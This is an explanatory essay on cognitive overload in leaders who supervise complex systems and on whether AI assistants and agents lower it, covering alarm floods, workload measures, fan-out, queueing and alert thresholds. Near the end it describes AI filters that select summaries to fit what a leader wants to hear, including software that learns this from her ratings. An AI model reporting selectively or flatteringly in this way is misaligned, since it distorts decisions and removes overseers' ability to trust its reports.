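# Cognitive overload in leaders who supervise complex systems, and whether AI assistants reduce it

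## What supervisors do, and how mental load is measured

Supervisory control is work in which a person sets goals for automated systems or for other people, monitors them and steps in when needed. Control-room supervisors do this all day, and military commanders, doctors in charge of emergency departments and heads of companies do it in a looser sense. Many of them receive more information than they can examine. One proposed remedy is the AI assistant, which is software that selects, ranks, summarises or interprets information for a person, or recommends an action. It is disputed whether such software lowers the total demand on a leader's attention or replaces one kind of work with another, and whether it changes what the leader decides.

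A story from a chemical plant shows the difficulty. Reg, a control-room operator, is reading the monthly production summary when an alarm sounds. A reactor has tripped, meaning its emergency system has shut it down, and by the time Reg has the alarm list on his screen, five more alarms have come in. He finds the immediate cause, a closed valve on the reactor's inlet, sends a colleague to look at it, and spends the next twenty minutes trying to keep the rest of the plant running. Alarms arrive at more than 30 a minute throughout, and he keeps silencing them without looking at the list. When he opens it, half an hour in, it is eight pages long, and over half the entries are high priority. He pages through it quickly and misses an alarm in the middle of page five for a high level in a surge tank. A little later, gas escapes and ignites.

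Reg's story comes from a report that Bransby and Jenkins wrote for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator. Foord reprints it in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction*. Bransby and Jenkins say the people and the plant are fictional, but they based the way Reg uses the alarm system on real events and on one plant trip that somebody observed. Similar things have happened in real accidents. At the Milford Haven refinery, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*

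In the ten minutes after a major upset, Reg gets about three hundred alarms, or about one every two seconds. The British industry guide on alarm systems, EEMUA 191, puts the manageable number for that period at under ten. Process engineers call this an alarm flood. It is a form of information overload, in which more information arrives than a person can process in the time available, so their decisions get worse.

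### Who counts as a leader

Reg runs equipment and has no staff, so he is at most a borderline leader. The EEMUA guide does count supervisors who help in the control room among the main users of its alarms. Here, "leader" covers control-room supervisors, incident and military commanders, clinical leads, senior managers, and people in charge of several AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a many-step task with little human input.

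A plant supervisor and a chief executive can reasonably be grouped together, because engineers borrowed the term "supervisory control" from management, where a director gives subordinates their jobs, receives reports at intervals and adjusts the plan. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a chapter on military command by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes the engineering equivalent, in which a person intermittently sends commands to a computer and receives feedback about the process it controls. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, wrote that such jobs require people to take in large quantities of information fast, draw fairly complex inferences from it and make decisions that can be very costly. They found jobs of this kind in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban transit and the monitoring of hospital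 patients.

The differences still matter when a result from one group is applied to another. A plant operator reads instruments and usually learns within minutes whether an action worked, while a senior manager mostly reads what other people have written and may wait months for the outcome. Researchers have studied operators far more than managers, because operators sit in one place and do a task that a laboratory can copy. Findings about alarms and screens therefore apply quite directly to shift supervisors, but applying them to senior managers requires further argument.

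### Too much load and too little

Cognitive load, or mental workload, is the share of a person's limited attention and working memory that a task takes up. *Cognitive task analysis and workload classification* (Knisely, Joyner and Vaughn-Cooke, 2021) defines it more narrowly as the effort a task requires of working memory, and stresses that nobody can observe it directly.

Mental load is different from situation awareness, which is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Reg's load is high, and his awareness is very uneven. He perceives that the reactor has tripped, understands why, and foresees that the distillation columns will follow. But he has not noticed what is happening in the surge tank, so he cannot understand it or foresee what it will lead to. A supervisor on a quiet night can be just as unaware with almost no load.

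That second case is underload, and it harms monitoring too. Cummings and colleagues adapt an old psychological rule, the Yerkes-Dodson law of 1908, to draw performance as a hump: poor when workload is low, best at a moderate level, poor again when it is high. The curve is a sketch. Where the top lies depends on the task, the level of automation, the pace of events, training and experience, and the chapter treats predicting it as an unsolved problem. (One of its few fixed points is a missile-control simulation in which performance fell at 16 missiles, compared with 8 and 12. The number of systems that one person can supervise at once without neglecting any is called fan-out.)

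Automation tends to push supervisors towards either too little mental load or too much. It takes over the routine work, which leaves them long stretches of watching, but they must still handle the cases it cannot manage, often all at once. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, review research on people who have moved from doing a task to supervising it, and list falling vigilance among the consequences. One countermeasure that Cummings and colleagues describe is to add load deliberately by switching the automation off for a while every hour, so that the operator has to do the work by hand and stays alert.

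The timing of mental load seems to matter as well as the amount. In an experiment on control-room monitoring, Knisely and colleagues found that large, sudden spikes in workload were associated with worse performance, while a steady, raised level was associated with better performance. If that holds outside the laboratory, an assistant that reduces work during quiet periods but not during spikes could lower a supervisor's average load without helping when help is most needed.

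### How researchers measure load

Mental load is usually measured with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Sandra Hart developed it at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s, and NASA now calls it the gold standard for measuring subjective workload. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. After a task, the person marks each scale on a line of 20 equal steps, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good (0) to poor (100), so a higher number indicates more load on every scale.

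Next come the weights. The person sees every possible pair of scales, 15 pairs in all, and picks the member of each pair that contributed more to the workload of this task. The number of times a scale wins is its weight, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15:

score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

The reason for this procedure, according to NASA's manual, is that people mean different things by "workload" and tasks load people in different ways. A plain average would therefore include scales that have little to do with the task. The weighted scores varied much less between raters than a single overall rating did.

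A single figure can also hide a lot of detail. The ratings below are invented examples for a supervisor who works one shift without an AI assistant and another with one.

| Scale | Weight | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 90 | 60 |
| Temporal demand | 4 | 80 | 80 |
| Effort | 3 | 60 | 80 |
| Frustration | 2 | 50 | 95 |
| Performance | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 10 |
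| **Weighted score** | | **72.7** | **72.7** |

The total score is the same, but the supervisor now has less to think through, feels much more irritation and has to put in much more effort. A study that publishes only the total is of limited use for finding out whether an assistant replaces one kind of work with another, because that requires looking at the six scales separately.

The weighting also has flaws. *Weight watchers*, a critique of the method, points out that a person cannot directly say that two scales matter equally, and that anyone who answers all the pairs consistently ranks the scales in a strict order. The weights are then always 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, whatever the task, so the lowest scale doesn't count even if it mattered a little.

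The six scales also leave out fatigue and boredom. An earlier version had a fatigue scale, but NASA's researchers dropped it as irrelevant to workload. A drowsy supervisor who is missing signals may honestly report a low score.

NASA's developers tested the index in laboratory tasks, simulated flight and simulations of supervisory control, where each task has a beginning and an end. The index is harder to use with a manager, whose day doesn't divide up this way, or a commander, who cannot stop to fill in a form. Collecting ratings afterwards partly solves this. In a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation, people who rated their load while watching a replay gave ratings close to those they had given during the task, though a replay of a week of management is harder to get.

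Researchers can also measure mental load without relying on self-reports. In a second-task test, the researcher adds a small job, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds, and records how quickly and reliably the person does it. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main task has used up the person's spare capacity. But the extra job adds to the load, so researchers cannot use it in a real emergency. It also measures only the kind of capacity that both tasks share, so someone absorbed in reading a screen may still respond promptly to a tone.

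Bodily signals can be measured without giving the supervisor an extra task. Mental effort tends to widen the pupils and make the intervals between heartbeats more regular. But pupils also react to light, and the heart to exertion and fear, and an incident commander may meet all three within a minute. Cummings and colleagues warn that such readings are very noisy and vary extremely between individuals, and they judged the technology of the mid-2000s unfit for operational use. It works better for comparing one person's load under two conditions than for comparing the loads of different people.

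Researchers measure awareness separately from mental load, and the methods are no more settled. A common one is to interrupt a simulation and ask the person what is happening. Critics suspect that the interruptions disturb the task and that people behave differently once they expect questions. Asking people to rate their own awareness avoids these problems, but the ratings reflect how aware people think they are more than what they know.

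Another weakness of all the load measures is that a low reading can mean either that the work became easier or that the person stopped doing part of it. OE Digital's *Cause for alarm* reports that when several hundred alarms arrive in the ten minutes after an upset, the control room operator in effect abandons the alarm system and acknowledges alarms without looking at them. This saves attention, and a questionnaire might well record it as lower load. People who use AI assistants can similarly skip checking the output. The time and attention a person spends checking what an assistant or agent has produced is its verification cost, and someone who accepts every summary unread spends none. To tell easier work from neglected work, a researcher needs another measure besides the load score, such as how many planted errors the person catches.

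### Where a machine can help

"Assistant" covers very different products. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard way to sort them. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

Most AI assistants fit the scheme fairly well. Filters belong mainly to gathering, since they determine which of Reg's alarms reach his screen. Summaries belong to analysis. Software might condense six hundred alarms into two lines, one on the closed valve and one on the surge tank. A recommendation to shut the unit down helps with choosing. An agent that opens the valve itself carries out the action, usually after going through the other three stages. The borders between stages are loose. Cummings and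 colleagues treat filtering as part of analysis, because software has to interpret an item before it can discard it. A ranked list also falls between stages, because the item at the top looks like the one to deal with first.

The degree of automation matters as much as the stage. Cummings and colleagues illustrate this with the Patriot missile system, which has two modes. In one, an operator must approve a launch. In the other, the computer launches unless the operator vetoes its decision within about 15 seconds. The computer does nearly the same work in both modes, but in the second the operator has to catch mistakes under time pressure instead of deciding whether to launch.

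Experience with alarms gives reason to doubt that the early stages are harmless, even though the person still makes the decision. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, reviewed attempts to cut the number of alarms and concluded that these had succeeded less than their designers expected, apparently because they deprived operators of information. Ranking alarms can also fail. Foord describes a gas platform with 6,000 alarms, half of them in the top priority class, where the operators said that the priorities did not help them decide which alarm to answer first.

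The four stages are a way to classify automation, but they are a weak guide to what people will do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex plants, agree with critics that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in real systems. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves started by observing that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it.

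One of these changes is automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not report it. Another is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. A third is the out-of-the-loop problem, the loss of awareness and skill that makes it hard to take over from automation when it fails. Somon and colleagues attribute this problem to the shift from doing a task to supervising it, and include over-reliance on dependable systems as part of it.

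None of the three necessarily shows up as mental load. Someone who follows bad advice may feel relieved, and someone who ignores good advice may feel no busier than before. Cummings and colleagues report an early test in which military personnel matched missiles to missions using two displays. One gave detailed tables with light filtering, and the users agreed that it caused too much work. The other was graphical and used an algorithm to narrow the options, but they felt it lacked the detail they needed to understand the problem.

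The same could happen to Reg. A filter that cut his eight pages of alarms to one would have spared him a lot of reading, but it could have prevented the accident only if the surge tank was on the remaining page. The evidence on AI assistants therefore has to show separately whether they reduce load and whether they improve decisions.

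## Theory: when an assistant saves more attention than it uses

Whether a filter would have spared Reg effort depends on what it removed from his screen and what it added. Simon (1971) proposed a general test for this in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. An information system, whether a computer or a new department, reduces the demand on other people's attention only if it absorbs more information that used to go to them than it produces. Simon reasoned that information uses up the attention of its recipients, so attention is scarce wherever information is plentiful.

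Absorbing information saves attention only if people used to receive that information. Suppose an assistant scans ten thousand maintenance records that nobody ever read and sends a plant manager five warnings a day. The warnings may be well worth having, but they add to her load because she never spent time on the records.

*Information and Attention*, a later commentary on the talk, reproduces Simon's two methods for saving attention. A system can store information that others would otherwise have to take in, or it can turn its input into output that takes fewer hours of attention. Hours are a better unit than pages, since a manager may need longer to check a one-line summary than to read the page it came from. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes another passage, in which Simon tells his friends to include their reading time when they work out what a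 newspaper costs them.

Simon's test covers a whole organisation, and a leader can save attention while the organisation loses it. A director who reads faster with an assistant's help may send more questions for other people to answer. The test also does not measure whether the system withheld the right things.

Ackoff (1967), in *Management Misinformation Systems*, had already argued that managers suffered more from a surplus of irrelevant information than from a lack of relevant information, though he agreed that they often lacked it. He thought designers were solving the wrong problem by focusing on the lack. By his own count, he received 43 hours' worth of unsolicited reading each week, and he had seen a 600-page stock report that managers received every day. He concluded that an information system should mainly filter and condense information.

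Ackoff also described an experiment on condensing. Experts picked four good and four poor articles on operations research, and experienced writers cut each one to two-thirds and to one-third of its length and wrote a short abstract of it. Graduate students then read one version of an article and took an exam that its author had written. Cutting an article to a third made no significant difference to the scores. Students who read only the abstract did worse on the good articles and better on the poor ones. Only two students read each version of each article, and Ackoff called the sample too small for general conclusions. Taking an exam on an article is also quite different from making a management decision. Still, the result fits the idea that a summary can save a lot of reading before it starts to lose content.

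Filtering is harder, because somebody has to know what is relevant. Ackoff thought that managers often don't know, and that a manager who doesn't understand a process plays it safe by asking for everything. For example, marketing managers at an oil company named almost seventy variables that they thought would help predict sales at new service stations. Researchers added about 50% more and built a forecast on the 35 or so that were statistically significant. Another team then made better predictions from traffic flow alone. If Ackoff is right, an assistant that lets leaders choose their own alerts and reports could easily reproduce the overload it is meant to reduce.

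### The work that automation leaves behind

Simon and Ackoff treat attention mainly as a quantity to save. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, asked what kind of work remains for people after automation. A designer who automates a plant leaves its operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the hardest, and the operator now gets less practice at the skills they require.

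Knowledge fades as manual skill does, because people find it harder to retrieve what they seldom use. Operators also lose track of the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from a computer has no time to do this. Something has probably gone wrong at that point, and Bainbridge argued that the operator then needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average.

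A made-up example illustrates the effect on load. A supervisor handles 100 cases a day, of which 80 take one minute and 20 take six, or 200 minutes in all. An assistant takes over the 80 easy cases, which should leave 120 minutes. But if the hard cases now take nine minutes each, because the supervisor is out of practice and has lost track of what is happening, the total is 180. Spot checks on a quarter of the easy cases, at a minute each, bring the total back to 200 minutes.

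Checking has problems of its own. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. And if a computer decides faster than a person can, using more factors, nobody can verify each decision as it happens. The supervisor can only ask whether the decisions look acceptable. She mentions a study in which computer help made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. (Other studies she reviews suggest that help is more useful when the workload is high. Simulator experiments have since measured such effects in more detail.)

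Bainbridge's examples come from process plants and flight decks. Her argument about knowledge plausibly applies to executives who read only summaries, but she has no evidence about them.

### Net load

The costs so far fit into a simple sum, measured in minutes of the leader's attention:

net saving = load removed − (reading + checking + interruption + repair)

Load removed is the work the leader no longer does. Reading is the time it takes to read the assistant's output, and checking is the effort of verifying it. Interruption includes the time the leader needs to resume the work an alert interrupted. Repair is the work of finding and undoing the assistant's mistakes.

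A hypothetical manager gets 40 reports a day and spends three minutes on each, or 120 minutes in all. An assistant starts summarising them for her. She reads each summary in half a minute (20 minutes) and compares ten of them with the originals at three minutes each (30 minutes). Six urgent notices take four minutes each (24 minutes), and one misleading summary takes 20 minutes to put right. The total is 94 minutes, so she saves 26. If she checked 20 summaries instead of ten, the total would be 124 minutes, four more than without the assistant.

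Checking nothing could save her an hour but would probably leave her more to repair, perhaps months later. Ackoff described a company division that had bought about $2 million of computer equipment to control its stock. A year or so later it wanted to replace the equipment with something far more expensive, and the chairman asked Ackoff for advice. Ackoff requested a list of about thirty overstocked parts and, with the system's designer, began plotting their stock levels from old daily reports. For more than half of the parts, the program was reordering when stock reached the maximum allowed level instead of the reorder point. By the end of the day he had calculated that the system cost almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced. Any of the managers could have asked the same questions, but they didn't feel competent to.

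*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) formally models the trade-off between checking an AI's output and repairing its errors. In the model, a worker checks the output over several rounds, each of which takes effort and has some probability of revealing an error. If each round caught half of the remaining errors, one round would catch 50%, two 75% and three 87.5%, so the third would take as much effort as the first and find a quarter as many errors. This calculation assumes that later rounds are as likely as the first to catch a remaining error, which is doubtful when a tired manager rereads the same summary.

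*When Should Users Check?* (2025) divides the time spent checking and correcting an AI agent's work into four parts: confirming that a step is correct, diagnosing where things went wrong, correcting the mistake, and having the agent redo the steps after it. Confirming every step takes a lot of time, but a user who checks only at the end may have to trace an early mistake through everything that followed. The paper's model therefore places checks where they minimise the expected total time. It treats a check as revealing whether the work is correct, but in user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026), participants who reviewed a log of an agent's steps missed small but consequential errors.

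Some checking also happens where the leader doesn't see it. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), when people stop approving each step, somebody must decide beforehand what the agent may do, and somebody must validate the result afterwards. The leader may get a short report that doesn't show the step at which the decisive action occurred. If other staff do the extra work, the leader's own calculation will show a saving even when the organisation has saved no attention overall, and the system then fails Simon's test.

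A more basic weakness of the formula is that it treats the quantities as fixed. Bainbridge's argument implies that checking gets slower or worse as the supervisor loses practice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) allows for this by making practice compete with other work for a person's limited time. In that model, more practice and quicker feedback both increase the amount of work a person can verify, so managers who wait months to learn whether a decision was right would be able to verify less.

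### How many systems one person can supervise

A supervisor of several systems has a further constraint, because each minute spent on one system is unavailable to the others. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to understand its situation and give it new instructions. Each robot therefore takes up this share of the person's time:

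interaction / (interaction + neglect)

One divided by that share gives the number of robots that fill the person's time completely:

fan-out = (neglect + interaction) / interaction = neglect / interaction + 1

If each system can be neglected for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of interaction, it takes up 2 minutes of every 12, so the supervisor can handle six. If an assistant diagnoses problems and cuts the interaction to 1 minute, but its diagnosis takes 2 minutes to check, each system needs 3 minutes of attention and fan-out falls to 10 / 3 + 1, or about 4.3. The assistant would break even if checking took 1 minute.

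An assistant can also save more attention than it uses by making contact less frequent. If each system could run for 20 minutes instead of 10, fan-out would be about 7.7 even with 3 minutes of attention each time. Olsen and Goodrich warn, though, that longer neglect times may require more elaborate instructions. Their example is a robot that could work alone for a long time, but only if its user described the world to it in formal logic.

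Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* with simulated robots searching a maze. In the main test, eight people competed for cash prizes, each with 18 robots available. The cleverest robots stayed active for more than three times as long per command as the simplest, and the average number active at once rose from about 1.5 to 5.1. The calculated interaction effort was about the same for all the robot types, as the researchers had predicted for robots that share one interface. But they calculated that effort from the fan-out equation itself, because they couldn't time people's thinking.

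In further tests, the researchers slowed down one type of robot so that each person could run more of them. The calculated effort per robot rose from about 2.5 to 3.5, probably because a person with more systems has more to monitor and more situations to remember. The equation then fails, because dividing neglect time by an interaction time measured on one or two systems overestimates how many systems a person can run.

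The "plus one" also assumes that a system is working while it has the supervisor's attention. This is true of a car, which moves while the driver steers, but not of an AI agent that stops and waits for approval. The supervisor in the example can still look after six such agents, but on average only five of them will be working.

Software that ranks systems by need saves the supervisor from choosing which one to look at next. But Olsen and Goodrich point out that it can make it harder to work out what is going on in that system, because the supervisor may not know why the software picked it. A poor ranking may be worse than taking the systems in turn. For example, a security display that puts the camera with the most movement first will direct the guard to swaying trees on a windy night.

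### Waiting

In the example, a supervisor with six systems is busy every minute. That works only if the systems need attention one after another, at perfect intervals. In practice, two will sometimes need attention at the same time, and one will have to wait.

Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, note that an unmanned aircraft waits while the operator deals with it, while the operator deals with others, and while the operator has not yet responded to its new situation. A rough correction to the fan-out formula adds the extra waiting to the interaction time. If each system in the assistant example also waits 2 minutes per cycle, fan-out drops from 4.3 to 3 (10 / 5 + 1). The correction counts a system's idle minutes as if the supervisor had spent them, so it is better read as a penalty for delay than as a measure of workload.

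In a simulation reported in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), accounting for waits cut the predicted number of aircraft one operator could control by up to 67%, mostly because operators had lost situation awareness. The number still fell by 36% when the automation was advanced enough that the operator handled only exceptions. An assistant that handles routine requests can therefore shorten the queue without removing the delay that occurs when a supervisor fails to notice a problem.

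Queueing theory explains why delays grow so quickly when a supervisor is nearly always busy. Ackoff remarked that very few of its results are obvious to managers. In the simplest queue, cases arrive at random, one person handles them in order, and they take 2 minutes on average, with many short ones and a few long ones. "Use" is the share of the person's time that the cases fill. A new case waits 2 minutes, on average, for each unfinished case ahead of it. The number ahead equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a case spends waiting and being handled, so:

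wait = use × (wait + 2)

which gives

wait = 2 × use / (1 − use)

| Cases per hour | Use of the supervisor's time | Mean wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 21 | 70% | 4.7 |
| 24 | 80% | 8.0 |
| 27 | 90% | 18.0 |
| 28.5 | 95% | 38.0 |

Going from 21 to 27 cases an hour increases the work by less than a third but almost quadruples the wait. A supervisor who is busy 90% of the time has only 6 free minutes an hour to catch up after several cases arrive together.

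A small change in checking time can therefore have a large effect on waits. If checking adds half a minute to each case for the supervisor with 21 cases an hour, the share of their time in use rises from 70% to 87.5%, and the mean wait rises from 4.7 minutes to 17.5. For the supervisor with 27 cases an hour, an assistant that saves half a minute per case cuts the mean wait from 18 minutes to about 3. An assistant that looks almost useless in a quiet control room could look excellent in a busy one.

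Real queues differ from this one in several ways. If every case took exactly 2 minutes, the waits would be half as long, though they would grow just as steeply. Supervisors take urgent cases first, hurry when they fall behind, and drop some cases. With six systems, no more than five can wait at once, so the queue can't grow forever. In an emergency, the least accurate assumption is that cases arrive independently, because one fault in a plant sets off many alarms. When more work arrives than the person can do, as happened to Reg, the formula doesn't apply. The backlog keeps growing until the flood of work ends or the person starts to ignore it.

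### Setting an alert threshold

An assistant can also shorten the queue by forwarding fewer cases, but it will miss some real problems. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 events are real problems. On a sensitive setting, the assistant flags 95% of the real problems and 5% of the 990 harmless events, producing an average of 9.5 real alerts and 49.5 false ones. A stricter setting flags 80% of the real problems and 1% of the harmless events, producing an average of 8 real alerts and 9.9 false ones.

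| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts the leader sees | 59 | 18 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 16% | 45% |
| Real problems missed | 0.5 | 2 |
| Time at 2 minutes an alert | 118 minutes | 36 minutes |

Even the sensitive setting, which correctly classifies 95% of both real and harmless events, produces five false alerts for every real one, because harmless events are much more common. If only 1 event in 1,000 were real, about 2% of its alerts would be real.

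The strict setting saves 82 minutes but misses 1.5 more problems, or about 55 minutes saved for each extra miss. A sales director might gladly accept that trade for late orders, but it would be absurd for gas leaks. The choice depends on how much harm a miss does, which a supplier's advertised percentage of correct classifications doesn't measure.

The calculation assumes that the leader examines every alert and recognises the real ones. But a person who has just dismissed thirty false alerts may look less carefully at the next, so the sensitive setting could miss more problems than the calculated 0.5 per 1,000 events. False alerts also tend to come in clusters, as with the trees on the guard's screen, and a cluster can fill the leader's time even if the daily total looks manageable.

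The missed problems may also cluster by type. Two misses per 1,000 events may be tolerable if they are a random mixture, but a threshold could instead hide the same kind of fault every time, such as a slow leak that never moves any one reading very far. The leader would then never see that kind of fault among the alerts and would have no reason to suspect it existed.

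## Theory: how a filter gains influence over decisions

Whoever sets an alert threshold chooses which problems the leader will never consider, and so makes part of her decisions for her. Human staff gain the same influence when they condense information. March and Simon called this "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1993, first published in 1958). People draw a conclusion from evidence and pass it upward without the evidence or any doubts about it.

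Suppose a technician checks four sensors on a tank. Three readings are normal and one is high, but he thinks that sensor is faulty, so he tells the shift supervisor that the tank is fine. She tells the plant manager that the unit can restart. Both conclusions are reasonable, but the technician has in effect accepted a risk on the manager's behalf, because the manager doesn't know about the high reading and can't weigh it against a day's delay.

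He could have kept the doubt in his message with a few more words ("one sensor in four reads high"). Experts often leave out such doubts. According to *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, some feel that stating their uncertainty explicitly would convey more precision than they have. Decision makers must then guess how strong the evidence is.

Huber (1986), in *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval*, holds that decision makers' choices depend on their "information environment", the picture of the world that information gives them, and that communication inside the organisation largely creates this picture. He assumes this in his review and did not measure it, but it explains why it matters who writes the summary.

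### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) built a mathematical model of how better information gives a subordinate power. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Their examples include a board and its managers, and a chief executive and a division manager, so the model applies to leaders more directly than most research on supervision does.

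In the model, a leader and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, which all look alike at first. At least one project would be very bad for each of them, so neither wants to pick blindly. Both investigate, and the more effort each makes, the more likely they are to learn what every project is worth. If the leader learns this, she picks the project that is best for her, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate learns it, he makes the decision in practice, although she keeps the right to decide. He recommends the project that is best for him, and she approves it because it is still worth something to her on average and a blind choice could be a disaster.

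Her result depends on three quantities. L is the chance that she becomes informed, and S is the chance that he does. C is the closeness of their interests, measured as the share of her best possible benefit that she can expect from his favourite project. Leaving out the cost of her own effort:

leader's expected benefit = L + (1 − L) × S × C

S falls as L rises, because a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate. In the invented figures below, S is 1 − L, and the benefits are percentages of the best possible result.

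| | Attentive leader (L = 0.6, S = 0.4) | Overloaded leader (L = 0.2, S = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate's recommendation decides | 16% | 64% |
| Leader's benefit, close interests (C = 0.9) | 74% | 78% |
| Leader's benefit, distant interests (C = 0.3) | 65% | 39% |

The overloaded leader has lost control of most decisions. If her subordinate wants nearly the same things as she does, she is still better off, because he now investigates twice as well. If he doesn't, the overload leaves her much worse off. In the model, delegation can therefore be worth the loss of control when their interests are close. Aghion and Tirole also expect leaders to hand over formal authority mainly for decisions that matter little to them, matter a lot to the subordinate, or lie outside the leaders' experience.

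In Aghion and Tirole's model, an organisation does best when its leader is somewhat overloaded, meaning that she has so many subordinates that the last one costs more than he earns if everyone else's effort stays the same. The overload convinces subordinates that she will seldom interfere, so they show more initiative. They would have no reason to believe a mere promise to leave them alone. The model treats overload only as making attention harder to give, and does not include the possibility that a tired leader misjudges what she reads.

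Urgency has a similar effect. The less time a decision allows, the more likely the leader is to approve the proposal without finding out whether it suits her, and if her interests and the subordinate's are close enough, she doesn't check at all. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without developing the idea, that a subordinate with an unwelcome proposal might submit it late for this reason, though the lateness could make her suspicious.

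Evidence may fail to reach the leader because she has no time for it, but also because the subordinate chooses to withhold it. When their interests differ enough, anything that helps her investigate mainly raises the chance that she overrules him.

An AI assistant fits this model only in part, because the prospect of being overruled does not make software investigate less. If S stays at 0.8 whatever the leader does, and C is 0.9, an attentive leader gets 89% of the best result and an overloaded one gets 78%. Delegating to the software still saves the leader's attention, but it does not produce the extra initiative that made delegation worthwhile in the table.

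### What five reports can hide

Aghion and Tirole's leader can always inform herself by investigating. A filter can interfere with that too, if it supplies the material she investigates.

Suppose a plan is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A report on it contains a warning with probability 0.4 if the plan is unsafe and 0.1 if it is safe. Each warning therefore multiplies the odds that the plan is unsafe by 4 (0.4 / 0.1), and each report without a warning multiplies them by two-thirds (0.6 / 0.9). Twenty reports arrive, and 6 contain warnings:

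odds = 4⁶ × (2/3)¹⁴ ≈ 14 to 1

The plan is 93% likely to be unsafe, but the leader sees only five reports, all genuine and none containing a warning. If she takes them for a fair sample, she correctly calculates the odds that the plan is unsafe as (2/3)⁵, or about 0.13 to 1, which is a probability of 12%. She would probably cancel the plan at 93% and go ahead at 12%.

She is misled because she has a wrong belief about how her assistant chose the five reports, not because she read too little. If she had read only one line, that 6 of the 20 reports contain warnings, she would have ended at 93%. If she knew that her assistant always picks reports without warnings, she would learn almost nothing from the five and should stay at 50%, because a set of twenty nearly always includes five such reports even when the plan is unsafe.

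The calculation assumes that the reports are independent. If all six warnings came from one faulty sensor, 93% would be far too high, and a good filter would help by showing their common source. A leader needs to know where the reports come from as well as how many there are.

### Three sources of distortion

A selection can mislead through random errors, through a systematic slant, or because somebody has fitted it to what the leader wants to hear. The same twenty reports can produce very different estimates:

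| What the leader sees | Her estimate that the plan is unsafe |
|---|---|
| All 20 reports, 6 with warnings | 93% |
| 17 reports, 3 with warnings | 18% |
| 5 reports, none with warnings | 12% |
| 5 reports, all with warnings | 99.9% |

Random errors are not biased in any direction. An assistant that picked five of the twenty reports at random would show her no warnings about 13% of the time, leaving her just as wrong as before. But in those cases, another five picked at random from the remaining fifteen would include at least one warning 96% of the time, so a second look is a good defence.

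A systematic slant pushes every reader the same way, and a second look through the same filter doesn't help. Suppose the designers want fewer false alarms, so they make the software discard half of all warnings. The leader then sees 17 reports, 3 of them with warnings, and arrives at 18%. A slant is at least fairly easy to correct once she knows about it. If she knows the rule and that 20 reports came in, she can work out that the three missing ones all contained warnings, which brings her back to 93%.

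Selection fitted to the leader is harder to detect because it changes direction with the reader. One who favours the plan gets the five reassuring reports, while one who distrusts it gets five warnings and becomes almost certain that it is unsafe. Both feel well informed. An auditor who tests the filter on a neutral user may find nothing wrong, and even an average over many leaders may look balanced. Staff can do this out of fear or ambition. Software that learns from which summaries a leader opens or rates highly could pick up the same habit without anybody intending it. (Experiments on AI summaries and rankings test how much distortions of these kinds change decisions.)

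*Organizational Information Systems* considers how perception and motivation affect the messages that people in organisations pass on, but it gives more attention than earlier work to practical matters such as the workload of the unit handling a message and the message's priority. A leader who escapes overload by giving the reading to her staff may overload them and therefore get worse summaries.

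### Human staff and AI filters

Errors by several people are less likely to coincide than errors by several copies of one program. If three staff officers each have an independent 10% chance of missing a warning, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. Three copies of the same software, each with the same 10% chance, may share a blind spot and all miss it one time in ten. An organisation that uses one product in fifty units could make the same mistake in all of them on the same day. Human errors aren't fully independent either, since officers have similar training and may all be reluctant to tell the same commander the same thing. But a commander can choose people with different backgrounds, while finding out how much two AI products have learned from the same material is much harder.

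Accountability also works differently for software than for a human subordinate. Aghion and Tirole note that leaders can bring a subordinate's interests closer to their own through recruitment, training and career prospects. A staff officer knows that the commander may ask why a report was missing, and that the answer may affect the next promotion. Software has no career, and the closest equivalent to a subordinate's interests is the choices made by its supplier and by whoever configured it, neither of whom the leader may ever have met.

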